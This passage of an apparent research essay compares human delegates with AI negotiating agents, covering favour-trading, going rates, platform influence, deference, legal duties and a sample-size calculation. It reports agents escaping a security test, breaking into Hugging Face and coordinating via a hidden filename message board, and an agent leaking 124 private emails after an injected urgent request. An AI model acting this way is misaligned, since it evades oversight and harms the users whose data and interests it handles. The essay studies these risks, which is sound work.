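To trade favours, though, two delegates must recognise each other, remember what happened and expect to meet again. Many AI agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose" and that people can copy or repurpose them at will. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that an agent also usually presents its user's credentials, so it looks like the user to the other side. A dealer who receives emails in the names of 40 buyers may not realise that the same agent wrote them all.

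AI delegates may gain lasting identities. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain that would give agents verifiable identities and a reputation they could carry between jobs, though these had seen little use by early 2026. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want verifiable credentials, so that a bank or shop can check who runs an agent and what its user has authorised. Such records would make abuse easier to trace, but would also let delegates recognise each other from one client to the next. Genasci Smith and colleagues prefer short-lived credentials that cover a single task, which would make recognition harder. The company's name would still be visible, though, so car dealers could learn how CarEdge's agent usually behaves even if no single copy of it had a reputation.

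Without a reputation, AI delegates would also struggle to offer the commitment that Gilson and Mnookin saw in a cooperative lawyer, who is expensive to replace halfway through a case. A user can rewrite an AI agent's instructions without the other side knowing, so choosing a cooperative agent is weak evidence that the user will keep cooperating. The sign of favour-trading would be an agent that concedes more for its current client because the counterpart conceded to an earlier one.

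### Pressure of volume

A defender with 15 cases in a day can't spend an hour on one without taking that hour from the others. The human evidence on caseload is mixed, because Connecticut courts with few cases held trials about as rarely as busy ones, and no assignment study varied caseload alone.

Software delegates mostly don't face the limits on time that human lawyers and brokers do. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models settle almost instantly and that each additional negotiation costs little, so a provider with more cases can run more copies.

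A provider that sells unlimited negotiations for a flat subscription has an incentive to cut them short, because it pays for the computing. Suppose it handles a million negotiations a month and spends 2 cents on each round of bargaining. Cutting three rounds from every negotiation would save it $60,000 a month. If each user got a price $1 worse as a result, users would lose $1 million in total, and hardly any would notice. Cheong and colleagues list quietly rationing resources for lower-paying users as one way a provider might serve itself, though the real cases they cite concern other conduct. A provider that bills by the token has an incentive to prolong negotiations, like a lawyer who bills by the hour. Researchers could check for both problems by running the same cases with different limits on computing and comparing what the clients received.

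### Shared going rates

*LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 study of bargaining, compared people with language models in a sale where any price between $225,000 and $235,000 was acceptable to both sides. People settled at about $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini moved towards $225,000 whether they were buying or selling, so a seller using one of these agents could expect about $5,000 less. Every AI buyer opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller would take.

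There is strong evidence of going rates among people, in both real estate commissions and guilty pleas, though how much clients lose is less clear. These rates depend on insiders who know the customary figure and have little reason to open negotiations far from it. AI agents can have a customary figure from the start, because similar training may give them similar ideas of a reasonable price.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) suggests why such a figure might stick. Its agents accurately worked out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get better terms, and the final deals mostly followed the opening offers. Two agents that open near the customary figure will tend to finish near it, even if one client has an unusually strong case. That client would have the same problem as the defendants whose burglaries only looked "normal".

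An AI model's habits are easier to discover than a courthouse's, because anyone can run the model a thousand times. A car dealer has more reason to do this than a customer who buys one car, so the dealer will probably learn the model's customary price first. To find out whether a customary price is hurting clients, a researcher could make one client's case stronger and keep everything else the same. If the price hardly moved, the agents would be applying a going rate. That alone wouldn't show coordination, since each agent might make the same mistake whichever agent it faced.

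### Dependence on a common authority

A marketplace that takes 5 per cent of each sale earns $25 when a bicycle sells for $500, $26 when it sells for $520, and nothing when the buyer and seller walk away. The marketplace therefore cares much more about whether they agree than about who gets the better price. If it ran the agents on both sides, it could instruct both to be flexible, which would hurt clients who should have held out or walked away.

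Human delegates often depend on the same people. Lead lawyers in mass lawsuits need judges to appoint them, and agents at one brokerage may earn a bonus for selling the firm's listings to the firm's own buyers. The evidence is strongest for brokerages, where a disclosure law removed most of the link between agents' pay and in-house sales.

A platform has more control over AI delegates than a judge has over lawyers. Cheong and colleagues note that other people can try to persuade a human agent, but a provider shapes an AI agent's reasoning through training and filtering. The platform could therefore align two delegates that never communicate. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, coined the term "shadow principals" for developers who keep this kind of hidden influence over an agent that appears to work for someone else.

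So far there are only partial examples of these mechanisms among AI delegates. Anthropic ran every agent in Project Deal, but there was no sales fee to distort the bargaining. Mao and colleagues review a payment system from the cryptocurrency company OKX in which a broker keeps records, checks the buyer's credentials and answers queries from both sides. That job is more like a court clerk's than a judge's. A draft standard called ERC-8183 adds an evaluator that decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. An agent that repeatedly needs the same evaluator's approval may learn to please it. Amazon's shopping agent, which Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss, acts for the buyer, but Amazon also earns money from its own products and from advertisers. Users don't learn how the agent weighs those products against others.

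A marketplace could test whether its interest in closing sales influences agents by varying its fee for a completed sale without changing the agents' instructions. If agents closed more bad deals when the fee was higher, that interest would be influencing them somehow.

### Sanctions on those who break ranks

The Boston data suggest that agents avoided brokerages with a history of low commissions. Prosecutors withheld files from defenders who looked for loopholes, though the evidence for this comes from interviews, not counts. Such punishments work because insiders can see who has broken the custom and can hurt that person later.

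Reputation could still influence AI agents, which have no careers to damage, because their makers can lose customers. Under ERC-8183, reputation scores could change after each job. If counterparts could influence these scores, an agent that bargained hard for its client would get bad ratings, and later clients would find fewer sellers willing to deal with it. Its maker might then train it to be more agreeable. Kolt cites an argument by the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that makers of AI may be very sensitive to reputation and could train their systems accordingly. They meant this as a reason for optimism, but that depends on whether makers need the approval of clients or of counterparts.

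AI agents may also conform to a group even when nobody punishes them for deviating. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had used filenames to set up a hidden message board, and one agent reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". According to Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI thinks that training agents to assist other agents helped make them defer to each other. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that strong deference to a group makes large-scale collusion more likely. He also notes that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. All the agents worked for one company, so the episode is only indirect evidence about delegates with different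 principals.

A researcher could put one agent that refuses the customary terms among others that remember past deals. If the refusing agent's later clients got worse offers than other agents' clients with identical cases, the other agents would be punishing it.

### Deference and identical delegates

Some of the ways AI delegates fail have no close human precedent. Cheong and colleagues describe attorneys who accommodate opposing counsel and brokers who favour buyers likely to bring them business, and both get something in return. An AI agent may serve the other side without getting anything in return, because it processes everything it reads in the same way and can't reliably verify who wrote it. In one case they cite, an agent disclosed 124 emails containing details such as bank accounts and medical records after someone other than its owner called the request urgent.

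Li and Shi attribute models' tendency to obey whoever is speaking to the same training that makes chatbots flatter their users, though that doesn't explain why some models failed mostly by refusing. Liu found that instructions hidden in the counterpart's messages were the most effective form of pressure on average, but for nine of the 17 models another form worked at least as well.

Deference does not depend on repeated dealings, so an agent may sacrifice its client's interests to an agent it has never dealt with. Comparing pairs of agents that have dealt with each other before with pairs that have not would miss this, because clients in both groups would lose. If both agents defer, their mistakes may partly cancel out on price, but neither is likely to walk away from a deal it should refuse.

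A law firm normally needs both clients' informed consent to represent both sides of a sale. When the same AI model represents both sides, the two copies may have separate instructions and no shared memory, so it is unclear whether they count as one delegate or two. Their tendency to make the same choices could help them coordinate without having met, or make them fail together. Evidence on human similarity doesn't resolve this, because studies of lawyers who went to the same law school have conflicting results.

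The simplest experiment would use two models, A and B, and run the same cases with A on both sides, B on both sides, and one model on each side. In the mixed pairs, each model should represent the buyer and the seller equally often. If identical pairs closed more bad deals than we would expect from the mixed pairs' results, the similarity itself would be causing harm.

### Licences, liability and careers

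Cheong and colleagues argue that the law of agency uses a human agent's self-interest to enforce loyalty. A lawyer who betrays a client risks her income, licence and sometimes her freedom, but an AI agent has none of these to lose. Courts can also use licensing exams and malpractice cases to judge what to expect of a competent lawyer, while AI benchmarks rank models without setting a minimum standard.

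Riedl and Desai are more hopeful. They point out that courts already deal with agents whose instructions are incomplete, a problem researchers also face when they try to make AI act on human values. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai would add loyalty to the user and disclosure to the people the agent deals with. Cheong and colleagues reply that an agent loyal only to its user would be dangerous because it would ignore the provider's safety rules. But a loyal lawyer also refuses to hide evidence, which weakens this objection. The harder question is whether a company will train its agent to be loyal to users when that loyalty costs the company money.

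If the software can't be deterred, someone else has to bear the duty, and Genasci Smith and colleagues would put it on the companies that develop and deploy agents. An agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly, so they doubt that courts will impose this duty on their own and want Congress to act. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, avoid steering users towards the companies' partners in ways that harm those users, use the data only for the user's task unless the user consents, and get the user's approval before high-stakes actions. The proposal would start with fields such as finance and health care, where similar duties already exist.

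Lee would adapt existing agency law rather than abandon it. As The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises the proposal, Lee would reshape duties such as loyalty to account for developers' hidden influence. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews two other positions. The legal scholar Anat Lior rejects treating an AI system as an electronic person and would hold its maker responsible for the damage it causes. The "Law-Following AI" proposal would give agents legal duties without making them legal persons, and design them to refuse illegal orders. That would help when a user wants to cheat others, but it would do less to stop an agent from agreeing to a price that betrays its own user, because such a price is usually legal.

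Contracts may undo much of this. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, warns that parties can change agency duties by agreement and that providers often use their terms of service to limit damages and rule out class actions. Even with a strong duty, the woman who overpaid $25 in Riedl and Desai's example might never find out, and would be unlikely to sue if she did. If ten million buyers lost $25 each, the total would be $250 million. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore don't want to rely on private lawsuits. They would build on Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, which would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and prohibit agents from benefiting at the user's expense.

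These proposals define disloyalty differently. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) uses a legal definition that forbids an agent to benefit itself without the client's consent. An agent that blurts out its client's lowest price gains nothing, so it could pass this test. Liu's benchmark would count the same remark as a breach of confidentiality. Most failures in experiments so far have been of this kind, so a law that banned only self-dealing would not cover them.

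The brokers who steered Boston buyers had licences, and the lawyers who negotiated the Propulsid settlement had careers to protect, so the lack of licences and careers among AI delegates is easy to overrate. The lawyers' careers also gave them a reason to stay on good terms with judges and opponents, so an AI agent without a career lacks one restraint on collusion but also one motive for it.

### How the mechanisms compare

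| Mechanism | Human evidence | Likely transfer to AI | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin stake | Strong that pay matters, weaker on the size of the loss | Through the provider's pricing, fees or training | Same agent, with pricing plans assigned at random |
| Information advantage | Moderate | Strong, though users can check more cheaply | Agent learns at random that its user will check |
| Reputation with the counterpart | Moderate for faster cases, weak for harm to clients | Weak without lasting memory and identity | Randomise whether delegates have met |
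| Pressure of volume | Mixed | Weak for time, possible for computing costs | Same cases with different computing limits |
| Shared going rates | Strong that they exist, moderate for harm | Strong, even between strangers | Vary the strength of one client's case |
| Common authority | Moderate for brokerages, suggestive for judges | Strong where one platform runs both agents | Vary the platform's fee for a completed sale |
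| Sanctions | Moderate for brokers, mostly anecdotal for defenders | Uncertain, perhaps through ratings | Follow an agent that refuses customary terms |
| Deference to the speaker | No close precedent | Already present in many models | Pair two deferential agents |
| Same model on both sides | No close precedent | Unknown | Compare identical and mixed pairs |

The mechanisms most likely to carry over are those that don't require AI delegates to know each other. Favour-trading, which concerned observers of the criminal courts most, depends on memory and identity that many agents still lack. It is also the mechanism researchers could test most directly.

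### Randomising whether delegates have met

Suppose a researcher gives pairs of AI agents a lasting memory and has them negotiate used-car sales, with a new buyer and a new seller each time. In the acquainted group, the two agents in each pair have already handled ten sales against each other. In the group of strangers, each agent has handled ten sales against other agents. Both groups need the same amount of practice, because otherwise an effect of experience could be mistaken for an effect of acquaintance.

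The number of deals required depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect and how much prices vary for other reasons. With a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number for each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of prices and d is the difference to detect. Levitt and Syverson's estimate for Chicago homes, 3.7 per cent, is a reasonable benchmark for d. If σ is 10 per cent, which is an assumption, then n is about 115. If prices varied twice as much, the researcher would need about 460 deals per group. Detecting a gap of 1.5 per cent, closer to what later housing studies found, would take about 700.

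These figures assume that the deals are independent. Ten deals by the same pair of agents probably resemble one another, which makes them less informative than ten deals by different pairs. If the correlation between deals by the same pair were 0.1, the researcher would need 1.9 times as many deals, or about 220 per group. With AI agents, the researcher can reduce the number of cases needed by running each one twice, once with acquaintances and once with strangers, which courts can't do. If the two results had a correlation of 0.5, 58 independent cases, each run twice, would be enough.

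The price gap alone won't show who is cheating whom. If acquainted agents took turns, so that half the sellers got 3.7 per cent more and half got 3.7 per cent less, the average price would stay the same. The standard deviation would rise only from 10 to about 10.7 per cent, and detecting that would take roughly 1,900 deals per group. An easier test would be to plant a false memory by writing in one agent's notes that the counterpart gave up $300 to another of the agent's clients in last week's sale. If the agent then accepted less for today's client, it would be repaying the favour with that client's money.

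Researchers could erase agents' memories of past deals to help separate favour-trading from ordinary learning. If a client still did worse when only the counterpart remembered, the counterpart had probably learned how far her agent would go. If she did worse only when both agents remembered, an exchange of favours would be more likely. Researchers should also look beyond the price, since two agents who have dealt with each other before might agree on a normal price but poor terms for repairs or delivery.

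Finding no difference between the groups would be weak evidence that none exists, because with 115 independent deals in each group, the experiment would detect a true gap of 1.5 per cent only about one time in five.
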